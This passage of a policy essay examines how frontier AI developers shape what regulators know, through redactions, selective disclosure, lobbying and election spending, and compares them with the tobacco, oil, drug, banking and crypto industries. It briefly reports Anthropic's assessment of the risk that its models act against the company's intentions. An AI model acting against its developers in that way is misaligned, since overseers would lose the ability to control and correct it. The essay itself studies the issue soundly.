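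The same feature makes the promise less reliable. A company would owe the money only once it had become richer than most countries, which is when courts and legislatures would find it hardest to make the company pay. But the clause would probably give regulators less reason to be lenient than a stake would. The money is meant to benefit humanity rather than one government, and no agency would record a loss when it restricted a developer.

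OpenAI has already changed a promise of this kind. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, it limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their money and promised everything above that to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025, before it had paid anything under that promise, it abolished the limits in a restructuring that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed. The nonprofit received a stake of about 26% in the company instead. It may have done well from the exchange, since profits above the limit might never have come.

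Shares transferred now are more reliable than a pledge of future profits because the company has already given them up, which also makes them more expensive for the company. Suppose a developer offers either 5% of its stock today or a pledge of 20% of its profits once it becomes enormously profitable, and both percentages apply to the same future profits. The pledge is worth more to the public only if the company is more than 25% likely to keep it.

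Even shares depend on someone enforcing the law. A company that became more powerful than the state could issue new stock until the public's 5% was worth very little, move its best technology to another firm, or never pay a dividend. The public would be safer if the fund could sell some of its shares while courts still worked as they do today, but Sanders's bill forbids this.

With Anthropic's tax proposals, unlike a gift of shares, Congress can wait to set the rate until it knows how large the profits are, but by then the companies will have more money to fight the tax. Anthropic says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", but this doesn't commit it to pay anything until a tax becomes law. Sanders told Roll Call that the companies' ability to spend against their opponents in elections already hinders talks with them. A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *Public Warning* (2026)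 made a similar point about the new wealth from stock market listings and wanted to tax it now.

A developer and a government that didn't trust each other could agree to transfer the shares in stages. OpenAI might give 1% a year for five years, each installment worth about $8.5 billion at its last valuation. The government would lose the remaining installments if it broke the agreement, and OpenAI would lose the government's goodwill if it stopped the transfers, so both would have more reason to keep their word than with a single transfer. But a regulator who restricted a model in the second year would put up to $34 billion of public money at risk. If the government already owned the full 5%, a 20% fall in OpenAI's value would cost it about $8.5 billion, a quarter as much.

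## Control of what regulators know

Regulators have to estimate how much a restriction would help the public and how much it would cost the company, although the model of a state shareholding assumed that they know both. AI companies hold much of the evidence for these estimates, and a company that controls this evidence can influence a decision without giving anyone a job, a share or a dividend.

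### What companies know first

Developers learn what a model can do before anyone else because they test it before release. They also build models they don't release. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered one called Model 2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, could only guess whether the company had specialized it for internal work or thought it too dangerous to sell. Anthropic's report described the situation as of July 15, so it was already out of date when it was published.

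Companies also learn of incidents first and may not report them. In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and stolen details about its technology. Executives told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had taken no customer data and had no known ties to a foreign government. Their decision may have been right, but officials had no chance to review it.

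Regulators find it just as hard to check how much a rule would burden a developer. If a developer says that an outside audit would delay a release by three months, the evidence is in its internal schedules and in what its engineers know. Only the developer knows what it plans to train next, which is a problem for any legislature that wants a rule in place before the model exists.

### When silence gives a company away

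The simplest way to use this advantage is to withhold bad news. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why this often fails. Suppose every developer has tested its model and knows the model's risk on a scale from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. A regulator who hears nothing from a company might assume the average, 50. Companies with scores below 50 then gain by publishing them. The companies that stay silent now all have scores above 50, so the regulator raises her estimate for them to 75, and those between 50 and 75 gain by publishing too. This continues until companies have published all but the worst results.

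This fails if companies can fake their results, if publishing is costly, or if the regulator can't tell whether a company ran the test. Ronald Dye, another economist, analyzed the last case in 1985. If only half the companies have tested, and the others can't prove that they haven't, a company with a bad score can withhold it and pass as untested.

Let t be the highest score that a tested company will publish. The silent group then contains all the untested companies, whose average risk is 50, and the tested companies with scores above t. A company whose score is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so t has to equal the average risk of the silent group. If p is the share of companies that have tested, the solution is

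t = 100 × (1 − √(1 − p)) / p

When p is one half, t is about 59. Out of 200 companies, 100 have not tested. Another 41 have tested and stay silent, with an average score of about 79. The average score of all 141 silent companies is about 59, so the regulator treats a silent company that knows its score is 90 as if its score were about 59.

| Share of companies that have tested | Highest score a company publishes | Share of tested companies that stay silent |
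|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51 | 49% |
| 50% | 59 | 41% |
| 90% | 76 | 24% |
| 99% | 91 | 9% |
| 100% | 100 | None |

Even when 99% of companies have tested, nearly a tenth of them can still hide their results. A regulator would therefore learn a lot just from a reliable record of which tests each company had run. But forcing companies to publish every result can discourage testing. The regulator would know that a company that published nothing hadn't tested, and would treat it as if it had scored 50. A company that did test would also expect to score 50 on average, so it would have no reason to pay for the test unless the law also required testing.

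A company that stays silent can also wait longer for approval. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator who knows that others will later judge her decision with information she doesn't have. When she is unsure about a product, she limits or delays its approval, even if no new information is coming.

Some companies have tried to stop people from sharing damaging information about them. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise in writing never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman apologized, and OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's shares and would stop asking for the promise. The threat could have worked without being carried out, because employees with most of their wealth in the company had a strong reason to sign.

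### Redactions and the terms for outside testers

A company can also show an outsider the evidence and control what the outsider publishes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews, reviewed internal data and took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

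Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because competitors could use the confidential material to speed up their own work.

The reason for the redactions is plausible. An account of how Anthropic doubled its rate of progress would be valuable to every competitor, and spreading it could make the race more dangerous. But because an honest company would redact trade secrets too, a regulator can't treat the redactions as a sign of bad news. The untested companies in Dye's model have the same effect, since they stay silent only because they have no results to report.

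METR had secured the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This helps readers by telling them that the evidence exists, but they still can't judge it themselves. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so a regulator has to accept METR's judgment on points where another expert might disagree.

Earlier redactions seem to have mattered less:

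- For METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, OpenAI removed some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances. Sato, a METR employee, wrote that this changed neither the conclusions nor the tone.
- Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing else that was important to its conclusions.
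- Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its February 2026 risk report. METR read them, and the company answered more than two dozen of its questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

Companies may be getting more secretive as their secrets become more valuable. Another possible explanation is that METR saw much more in the autumn than before, so Anthropic had more to redact.

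For the Frontier Risk Report, each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. Outside testers also need a company's permission to test its next model, which gives them some reason to avoid a harsh verdict on the current one, even if they aren't paid. If METR felt that pressure, it didn't give in to it entirely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

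### A true statement that misleads

METR's access also revealed a case of selective release. In its public report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

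The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't false, and a law against false statements wouldn't cover it. But a legislator who read it would probably have imagined something well short of a doubling, and would not have known that Anthropic was unsure. The difference between the two versions came to light about three months after the report came out, and only because someone outside the company had read both.

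### Secrecy inside the government

Officials can also keep information from the public. In early November, the US administration was still withholding its framework for testing top models. It may have good reasons, since a developer that knew the exact test could train a model to pass it, and a description of dangerous capabilities could help criminals.

The secrecy still gives an advantage to developers that have been through the process, because they know what officials asked and what satisfied them, while Congress, state regulators and new competitors don't. If officials approved a risky model because they trusted its maker, nobody outside would find out. No public evidence shows that any developer asked for this secrecy, and it can also hurt developers, who have no published standard to hold officials to.

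The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which handles the reviews, used to be called the AI Safety Institute. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Less than a year later, the administration wanted to review new models itself. The UK's institute has a similar problem with openness. For security and intellectual property reasons, it often doesn't publish its test results or reveal whether companies acted on them.

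### Why competitors may not fill the gap

Asking a developer's rivals may not help a regulator who distrusts that developer. Callander and Li (2024) explain why in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*. In their model, a regulator decides whether to allow a new technology that could replace an existing product. The incumbent, which sells the existing product, and its challengers all know how good each new product would be, but they can only make recommendations, not prove anything. Whichever company has the best product takes the whole market.

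If the incumbent is the only developer, the regulator can trust it, because it will recommend the new technology only if it is better than the old one. Once there are challengers, the incumbent keeps quiet about a good technology that would let one of them win. The challengers earn nothing from the old technology, so they recommend the new one whenever they would win with it, even if it is harmful. A cautious regulator therefore listens only to the incumbent.

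Suppose each company's new product has an even chance of being better than the existing one. With one company, the new product is an improvement half the time, and the regulator approves it whenever it is. With five companies, at least one product is an improvement about 97% of the time. But the incumbent recommends approval only when its own product is the best of the five and better than the existing one, which happens about 19% of the time. Competition therefore makes approval less likely even though it improves the technology.

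Callander and Li apply this to FM radio in the 1930s. The incumbent, RCA, warned that FM would interfere with existing AM stations and television, and US regulators restricted FM. It arrived more than a decade late, and RCA was then able to profit from it.

American policy on frontier AI is closer to another case in the model, where competition is so strong that the regulator allows the technology by default and blocks it only if no company recommends it. The more challengers there are, the more likely one of them would win with a harmful technology and recommend it. The regulator would then allow it, even though the incumbent had advised against it.

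The model leaves out evidence that a regulator can check, which rivals sometimes have. The June 2026 order against Anthropic followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that other people could test. Callander and Li acknowledge that with three or more companies, all of them telling the truth is an equilibrium, because the regulator can spot a single liar. They set this equilibrium aside because it requires companies to lobby when they have nothing to gain. In his later paper on AI, Callander was more hopeful and suggested that a politically divided industry might reveal more.

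### What policy experts have seen

The best survey of these methods in AI policy is based on 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues held in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, including four in Europe. The researchers did not contact anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy at the time.

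| Channel | Interviews | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering debate towards some problems and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing researchers who then advise officials |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding information or releasing it selectively |
| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives |
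| Media capture | 7 | Influencing journalists and what they publish |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money, or favors such as speaking invitations |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending officials more material than they can assess |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delaying the work of standards bodies |

Other channels, including the revolving door and personal networks, came up in fewer than seven interviews each.

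Agenda-setting often meant telling a simple story, such as that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, but it could also be highly technical. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military, which knows more of the statistics and can produce new ones. By this account, a company can win by choosing what the argument is about, even if all the numbers it provides are correct.

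As examples of information management, experts mentioned OpenAI's decision to publish less about GPT-4 than about earlier models, and developers' silence about their training data. One expert also described companies sharing flattering examples of responsible use to suggest that rules are unnecessary.

The counts reflect what a small group of experts had noticed, which may differ from what works. An interviewee can easily recognize agenda-setting in a speech but wouldn't know about a test result that a company had successfully hidden. The experts had also seen the list before they answered. They spoke before the AI super PACs existed and before governments began to enforce rules on general-purpose models, so donations would probably rank higher today.

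Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for similar patterns in 100 press articles published around the final EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. They found 249 cases that fit one of 27 patterns of capture. Stories that portrayed regulation as red tape or a threat to innovation were among the most common. But some regulation does slow innovation, and a company that argues this in public may be right. Carpenter and Moss's test would also require evidence that the argument moved policy away from the public interest.

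### Flooding regulators with detail

US agencies usually have to invite public comments before they adopt a rule. A company with a large staff could overwhelm officials with technical comments that nobody else has time to answer. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this "information capture".

AI companies don't seem to be controlling what regulators know through their public comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, then compared comments of equal length. Universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

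About half of businesses' comments cited their own research, a share that didn't differ reliably from that of other groups. But 64% of that research had not yet been through peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities. Tran and colleagues point out that the industry calls for evidence-based policy but supplies less evidence than its critics do.

Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. This suggests that companies leave detailed legal arguments to the associations that represent them, so a company's own comment may show only part of the work it has paid for.

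The study covers all kinds of businesses, not just AI developers, and a count of citations can't measure the most valuable information. A developer that describes an unpublished test has no source to cite, but officials may pay more attention to that test than to twenty academic papers. Companies can also send material privately. Comments may have little effect, whoever writes them. In earlier research that Tran and colleagues cite, agencies that mentioned a comment left the binding text unchanged about two thirds of the time.

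Disclosure laws could accidentally cause the same problem. According to a summary by aritang, the economist Roland Fryer argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that rules such as New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act generate paperwork that reveals nothing. His criticism may be too harsh, since a deadline for reporting incidents would have forced OpenAI to consider whether to report a theft like the one in 2023. But a regulator who receives hundreds of pages from each developer still needs someone who can find the important information in them.

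### Safety research as an argument against rules

Companies can use even sound research to influence regulators. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) describe how companies use the science of testing models to argue for voluntary rules. A developer says its tests are rigorous enough to show when a model needs stronger safeguards, so the public can rely on the company's own safety framework. It also says the science is too new to write into law, and proposes more research, which the industry helps to fund.

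Anthropic's Dario Amodei used the second half of this argument against the first version of California's SB 1047, calling the "nascency" of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." OpenAI had used the same word in a 2023 submission to the US government. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* objects that the government let industry expertise lead its approach to AI safety, and much of the industry then fought even the narrow requirements of SB 1047.

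Both claims can be true, because a test may be good enough to guide an engineer but too unreliable to justify a fine. A better way to judge the argument is to see whether a company drops it as the science improves. In November 2026, Amodei supported a law that included outside testing, so Anthropic did not treat "too early" as a permanent objection. Yew and Judge don't claim that the techniques are useless or that companies are insincere about them.

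Companies can also choose technical designs that put information out of a regulator's reach. If a messaging service encrypts messages so that it can't read them, it can't give officials their contents. Google told the EU that prioritizing privacy technologies would make it difficult to give regulators direct access to datasets, which a draft of the AI Act required. A regulator would find it hard to object to encryption because it does protect users.

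Companies pay for much of the research that officials later read. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help fund the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers, and Meta has paid university staff to develop tests for language models. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues worried that academics also depend on companies for the computing power to study large models. One of them noted that a company can find researchers who already agree with it and pay for them to be heard, without needing to change anyone's mind.

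A company can control its own research more easily than research done by outsiders. WIRED reported in December 2025 that Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left OpenAI after telling colleagues that its economic research team was turning into an advocacy arm. Other people told the magazine that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them. OpenAI said that it had expanded its economic research. The findings it allegedly held back have not been published, so outsiders can't tell how much harm they describe.

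A company can also pay for a campaign aimed at the public and let voters put pressure on officials. Anthropic's $40 million gift to Public First Action is one example. Because Anthropic announced the gift, people who see the group's advertisements can at least find out who helped pay for them.

### Do companies exaggerate danger or hide it?

Critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger of their products to obtain rules that hurt smaller rivals, and of hiding the danger to avoid rules altogether. The first accusation fits a recurring historical pattern that Dickinson describes, in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it, and the largest companies shape the rules. A developer that spread fear could therefore gain from the resulting law.

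The August risk report is evidence against the idea that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their models. If they did, their public claims should be more alarming than their private estimates, and outside testers should find less danger than the companies describe. But Anthropic's private version of the report was more worrying than the public one, and METR, an outside tester, thought the early-warning threshold might already have been crossed. Some alarming claims have also held up. Platformer reported that the National Security Agency was using a new AI model to search for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products, which it would be unlikely to do if the model's hacking ability were only marketing.

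The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed also worried more about concealment and weak rules than about companies using regulation against competitors, which came up in only three interviews. One expert said that barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. That reasoning is weaker for companies that build on cheaper or open models, because a badly designed rule could hurt them.

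Both charges can be true of the same company, because it gains most when officials think that AI in general is dangerous but its own models are safe. OpenAI's 2025 letter to the White House warned about DeepSeek, a competitor. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and gave AI's growing role in building new AI as his first concern. Only weeks earlier, Anthropic had told the public that its own speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. The two statements are consistent, but the more alarming one was about the whole industry.

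Companies do publish findings that make them look bad. In 2025 Anthropic released a report on the risk that its models might act against the company's intentions, along with an internal review and a separate review by METR. Anthropic called the risk of these actions contributing to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". It published the report voluntarily and described it as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy.

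In Dye's model, however, a company publishes a score of 55, even though it is worse than the average of 50, because the regulator would assume a silent company had scored 59. Publishing mildly bad news is therefore weak evidence of candor. It would be stronger evidence if the company published a result it could safely have hidden. Anthropic came close to this when it showed METR the private risk report and let METR publish the comparison, although it had already given up the right to hide that it was redacting anything.

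Some news that would worry regulators also appeals to investors. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before appeared on November 5, shortly before the company sold its shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the finding had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. A safety researcher could read it as a warning, but a shareholder could see a sign that Anthropic was pulling ahead. The theft at OpenAI had no such appeal to investors, and the company kept it quiet.

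## Comparison with other industries

Tobacco and oil companies kept damaging information from regulators for decades. Drug makers, banks and crypto companies relied more on lobbying and election spending, which AI companies now use too. These older cases give some idea of how long each kind of influence lasts and what ends it.

### Tobacco

By late 1953, experiments had shown that cigarette tar caused cancer in mice, and American cigarette makers risked losing customers and lawsuits. Their chief executives met in New York that December and hired a public relations firm. A few weeks later they published a "Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to pay for research into smoking and health. The research body they set up gave scientists more than $250 million over the next four decades, and industry lawyers chose some of the projects. Much of the research was competent, but it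 often dealt with other causes of disease, which helped the companies argue that the case against cigarettes was still unproven. Their strategy was to create doubt, which the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson called "our product" in a 1969 memo.

The tobacco industry also got a weak law in 1965, when Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets and barred states from requiring a stronger one, an early case of preemption. The Food and Drug Administration had no clear power over cigarettes until a 2009 law. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported even that law, and its competitors complained that the new limits on advertising would protect its lead. Smoking still fell, from about 42% of adults in 1965 to 25% in 1997, so the industry's campaign didn't stop the public from learning the truth, though nobody knows how many people would have quit sooner without it.

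Lawsuits did more than regulators to end the tobacco industry's campaign, because they forced the companies to hand over internal documents. In 1998 the four largest manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to close the industry's research body.

The settlement also gave the states a financial interest in cigarette sales. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before appealing a verdict in a consumer fraud case. The company said it might go bankrupt and miss a $2.6 billion payment to the states. The attorneys general of more than 30 states, many of which had been suing the company five years earlier, then asked for a smaller bond, and the judge reduced it.

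The Philip Morris case is better evidence than the Intel or General Motors cases that a government will protect a company that pays it. But the states protected Philip Morris from bankruptcy rather than from regulation. Nearly every state has raised its cigarette tax since the settlement, and many have banned smoking in bars and restaurants. A state that received AI dividends might similarly accept strict safety rules but resist a ban that threatened to bankrupt the companies.

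### Oil

Oil companies stood to lose sales if governments limited carbon emissions, and Exxon's own scientists understood early why governments might do so. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the company's forecasts with the warming that followed, using 16 temperature projections from 12 internal memos and scientific papers from 1977 to 2003. It counted a projection as accurate if it matched the observed warming within the margin of error.

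Ten of the 16 projections passed, or 63%. Some documents contained several versions of one forecast. When the researchers counted each document's forecasts once, ten of 12 passed, or 83%. On average, the company's scientists expected warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C, about the same as independent scientists expected. The researchers gave each projection a skill score. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one no better than assuming no warming scores zero. The company's projections averaged 67% to 75%, depending on the method. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66% by one of the same methods.

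ExxonMobil's public statements were very different. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions". His successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing the uncertainties in 2013.

Supran and colleagues are not neutral, since two of them have advised on lawsuits against oil companies, but other researchers can repeat their calculations. A more important limitation is that Exxon's knowledge was not very secret, since five of the 12 documents were published papers and government scientists were making equally good forecasts. The company gained influence by disputing findings that officials could already get from other sources.

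Unlike some regulators in other industries, a regulator of frontier AI may have no independent way to check what a company says. If a developer plays down what an unreleased model can do, government scientists have no forecast of their own to compare with the company's statement, unless outside testers have had access to the model.

In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap carbon emissions. The oil and gas industry spent about $175 million on federal lobbying that year, then a record for the industry. The Senate never voted on the bill, and the United States still has no federal price on carbon. The lobbying may not have been decisive, because senators from coal states had their own reasons to oppose the bill and the country was recovering from a recession. Journalists published the Exxon memos in 2015, and dozens of cities, counties and states have since sued oil companies.

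### Drug makers

The drug industry's main concern has been the price that Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, pays for medicines. Congress added drug coverage to Medicare in 2003 but barred the program from negotiating prices. Billy Tauzin, a Republican committee chairman in the House who helped write that law, became head of the industry's main trade group, PhRMA, in 2005. Nobody has shown that he did so in exchange for the job, but other members of Congress could see that helping the industry might lead to a well-paid job.

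The pharmaceutical and health product industry spent $4.7 billion on federal lobbying from 1999 to 2018, an average of $233 million a year in 2018 dollars and more than any other industry, according to *Lobbying Expenditures and Campaign Contributions by the Pharmaceutical and Health Product Industry* (Wouters, 2020). Spending peaked in 2009, when Congress was debating President Obama's health care law. PhRMA, a drug industry trade group, supported the law only after the administration and a senior senator promised that Medicare would still not negotiate drug prices and that cheaper medicines from Canada would stay out of the country.

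The industry aimed its campaign money just as carefully. Of the 40 members of Congress who received the most, 39 sat on committees that deal with health. The industry also gave $877 million at the state level, three quarters of it to ballot measure campaigns. It opposed three proposals to cut drug prices in California and Ohio, and voters rejected all three. But California voters also rejected a milder plan that the industry supported, which suggests that its money was more effective at stopping proposals than at passing them.

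Congress allowed Medicare to negotiate some prices in 2022, with only Democratic votes, and the first negotiated prices took effect in January 2026. The Congressional Budget Office expected negotiation to save about $100 billion over ten years, or $10 billion a year. At that rate, the industry's $233 million a year in lobbying would have paid for itself if it lowered the chance of negotiation in any given year by 2.3 percentage points. The ban on negotiation lasted 19 years, so the lobbying was probably a good investment, even if other opponents of negotiation deserve much of the credit.

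The drug industry is under permanent government scrutiny, and lobbying is a regular expense for it. It didn't cut back after it lost, and spent a record $457.3 million on lobbying in 2025, according to an OpenSecrets report carried by the radio station KNSI. By then, President Trump was trying to tie American drug prices to lower prices abroad. Bloomberg Government's *PhRMA Lobbying Remains Near Record High, PBMs Drop* (2026) reports that PhRMA, a trade group that strongly opposes the idea, spent nearly $38 million that year.

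### Banks

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American mortgage lenders made money by issuing loans quickly and selling them to investors. Several bills in Congress would have restricted the riskiest loans. *A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2011) tested whether lenders that lobbied on such bills behaved differently from those that didn't. It matched lobbying reports to records covering about 90% of American mortgage lending.

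The average loan was 1.97 times the borrower's annual income. For lenders that lobbied on mortgage rules, the ratio was 0.15 higher, or about 8%, after adjustment for the lender's size, the local market and other differences. A borrower earning $50,000 would have owed such a lender about $7,500 more. Lenders that lobbied also expanded faster, and in the areas where they had grown most, more borrowers were behind on their payments in 2008.

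Two further tests suggest that the lenders were fighting rules that would have affected them:

- Lenders that lobbied only on other financial subjects, such as money laundering, did not make larger loans relative to income.
- When a state passed a law against predatory lending, lenders that spent more on lobbying tightened their standards more than others did.

Igan and colleagues warn that lobbying may not have caused the risky lending. Lenders that already preferred risk had the most to lose from stricter rules, and so the most reason to lobby. Some may also have underestimated the danger. Whatever the cause, the pattern is useful to regulators, because the companies that fight a safety rule hardest may be the ones taking the risks it addresses.

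The researchers also point out that 93% of the bills to tighten regulation between 1999 and 2006 never became law, but around 95% of all bills in Congress fail, so this figure doesn't prove that the lobbyists succeeded. The federal regulator of national banks made a more revealing decision in 2004, when it declared that those banks did not have to obey many state laws against predatory lending. AI companies that want relief from state laws are asking for something similar, and the banking case shows the risk of removing state rules before a federal one is ready.

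The 2008 financial crisis discredited the financial industry's arguments, but the government still rescued it. Sixteen of the 20 lenders that had spent the most on lobbying received bailout money, although the largest and worst-hit banks would probably have received it anyway. Congress passed much stricter rules in 2010, then relaxed them for medium-sized banks in 2018.

### Crypto and Fairshake

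The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had argued for years that many crypto tokens were unregistered securities, and it brought more cases against crypto companies after the exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. If the courts agreed, exchanges such as Coinbase could lose much of their business. The industry responded with Fairshake, the super PAC network that Leading the Future later copied. Fairshake's main donors included Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which each gave $25 million within a few days in the spring of 2024, as Rowe (2024) reported. Coinbase's gift was about 0.4% of its revenue that year.

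Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $139 million on 58 congressional races in 2024, according to Blockport's *Crypto Built Political Machine That Reshaped U.S. Elections*. About $40 million of that was spent against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of crypto who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Brown lost, and Fairshake claimed credit for his defeat.

The industry then got much of what it wanted. In February 2025 the SEC dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase. In July President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which created federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar.

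The election spending explains only part of this. Trump had promised to replace the head of the SEC, and Fairshake stayed out of the presidential race, so it can't claim credit for the agency's change of policy. The GENIUS Act is better evidence of its influence, because the bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate and got 18. Some of those senators may have been thinking of Brown's defeat. Others may have wanted some rules for stablecoins, and the act requires issuers to hold safe reserves.

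Events in 2026 make the influence look weaker. In May, Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026) reported that crypto had the largest political war chest of any American industry. The industry's next priority was the Clarity Act, which would define how the government regulates other digital assets. The bill failed to advance in the Senate in September because Democrats and a handful of Republicans opposed it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*. The vote came seven weeks before the election, when the threat of hostile advertising should have been strongest.

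Brown also returned, and won. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that crypto groups spent about $64 million in Ohio, $40 million of it to support his Republican opponent. The industry had spent less against him there two years earlier, when he lost. Trump carried Ohio by 11 points in 2024, while Democrats did well nationally in 2026. The two results suggest that the national mood mattered more than the advertising, and that Fairshake claimed too much credit for his 2024 defeat.

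*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent supported the losing side. White argues that the network's power in Congress depended on fear of its dominance, so losing these races could hurt it more than losing the money. Leading the Future has the same problem, since legislators have now seen both networks lose expensive races.

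### The industries compared

The best common year for the table is 2025, though it doesn't work for every row. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* reports that OpenAI spent nearly $3 million on federal lobbying that year. The drug industry spent about 150 times as much. The table gives the period for all other figures, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

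| | Federal lobbying | Lobbying as a share of revenue | Election spending | Main source of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | About $70 million (1998) | — | — | Research that created doubt; later, payments to states |
| Oil and gas | About $175 million (2009) | — | Just under $263 million (2024 elections) | Disputing climate science |
| Drug makers | $457 million (2025) | 0.09% of US drug spending (1999–2018) | $41 million per federal election cycle (average, 1999–2018) | Steady lobbying of the committees that write health laws |
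| Mortgage lenders | About $500 million, on mortgage issues only (1999–2006) | — | At least $20.5 million from one lender, Ameriquest (2002–2006) | Opposing limits on risky loans |
| Crypto | — | — | $170 million (2026 elections) | Threat of election spending |
| OpenAI | Nearly $3 million (2025) | About 0.02% (2025) | See next row | Access and technical knowledge |
| Anthropic | $3.5 million (first half of 2026) | 0.02% (first half of 2026) | $79 million by all AI super PACs on Congress (2026 elections) | Access and technical knowledge |
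| Meta (not comparable) | $13.1 million (first half of 2026) | — | $65 million prepared for state races (2026 elections) | Lobbying and state election money |

Meta's figures are not comparable because they also cover social media, privacy and other subjects. For a similar reason, the table leaves out the nearly $130 million that lobbying firms earned from AI-related work in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Meta and Google led that spending.

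The election figure for oil, from Bloomberg Government's *Crypto's Political Machine Amasses $263 Million to Rival Big Oil* (2025), covers the entire industry's political giving, while the figures for crypto and AI cover super PACs. The figure for the drug industry's lobbying as a share of revenue is slightly too high, because its lobbying total includes makers of medical devices and supplements, whose sales don't count as drug spending.

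Even so, the difference in lobbying is too large to result only from how spending is counted. Relative to revenue, drug makers spend about four times as much as Anthropic or OpenAI. If Anthropic spent 0.09% of its annualized third-quarter 2026 revenue on federal lobbying, it would spend about $60 million a year, compared with about $8 million at its second-quarter rate of lobbying spending. Frontier-dependent companies could therefore lobby far more than they do and stay within what is normal for a heavily regulated industry.

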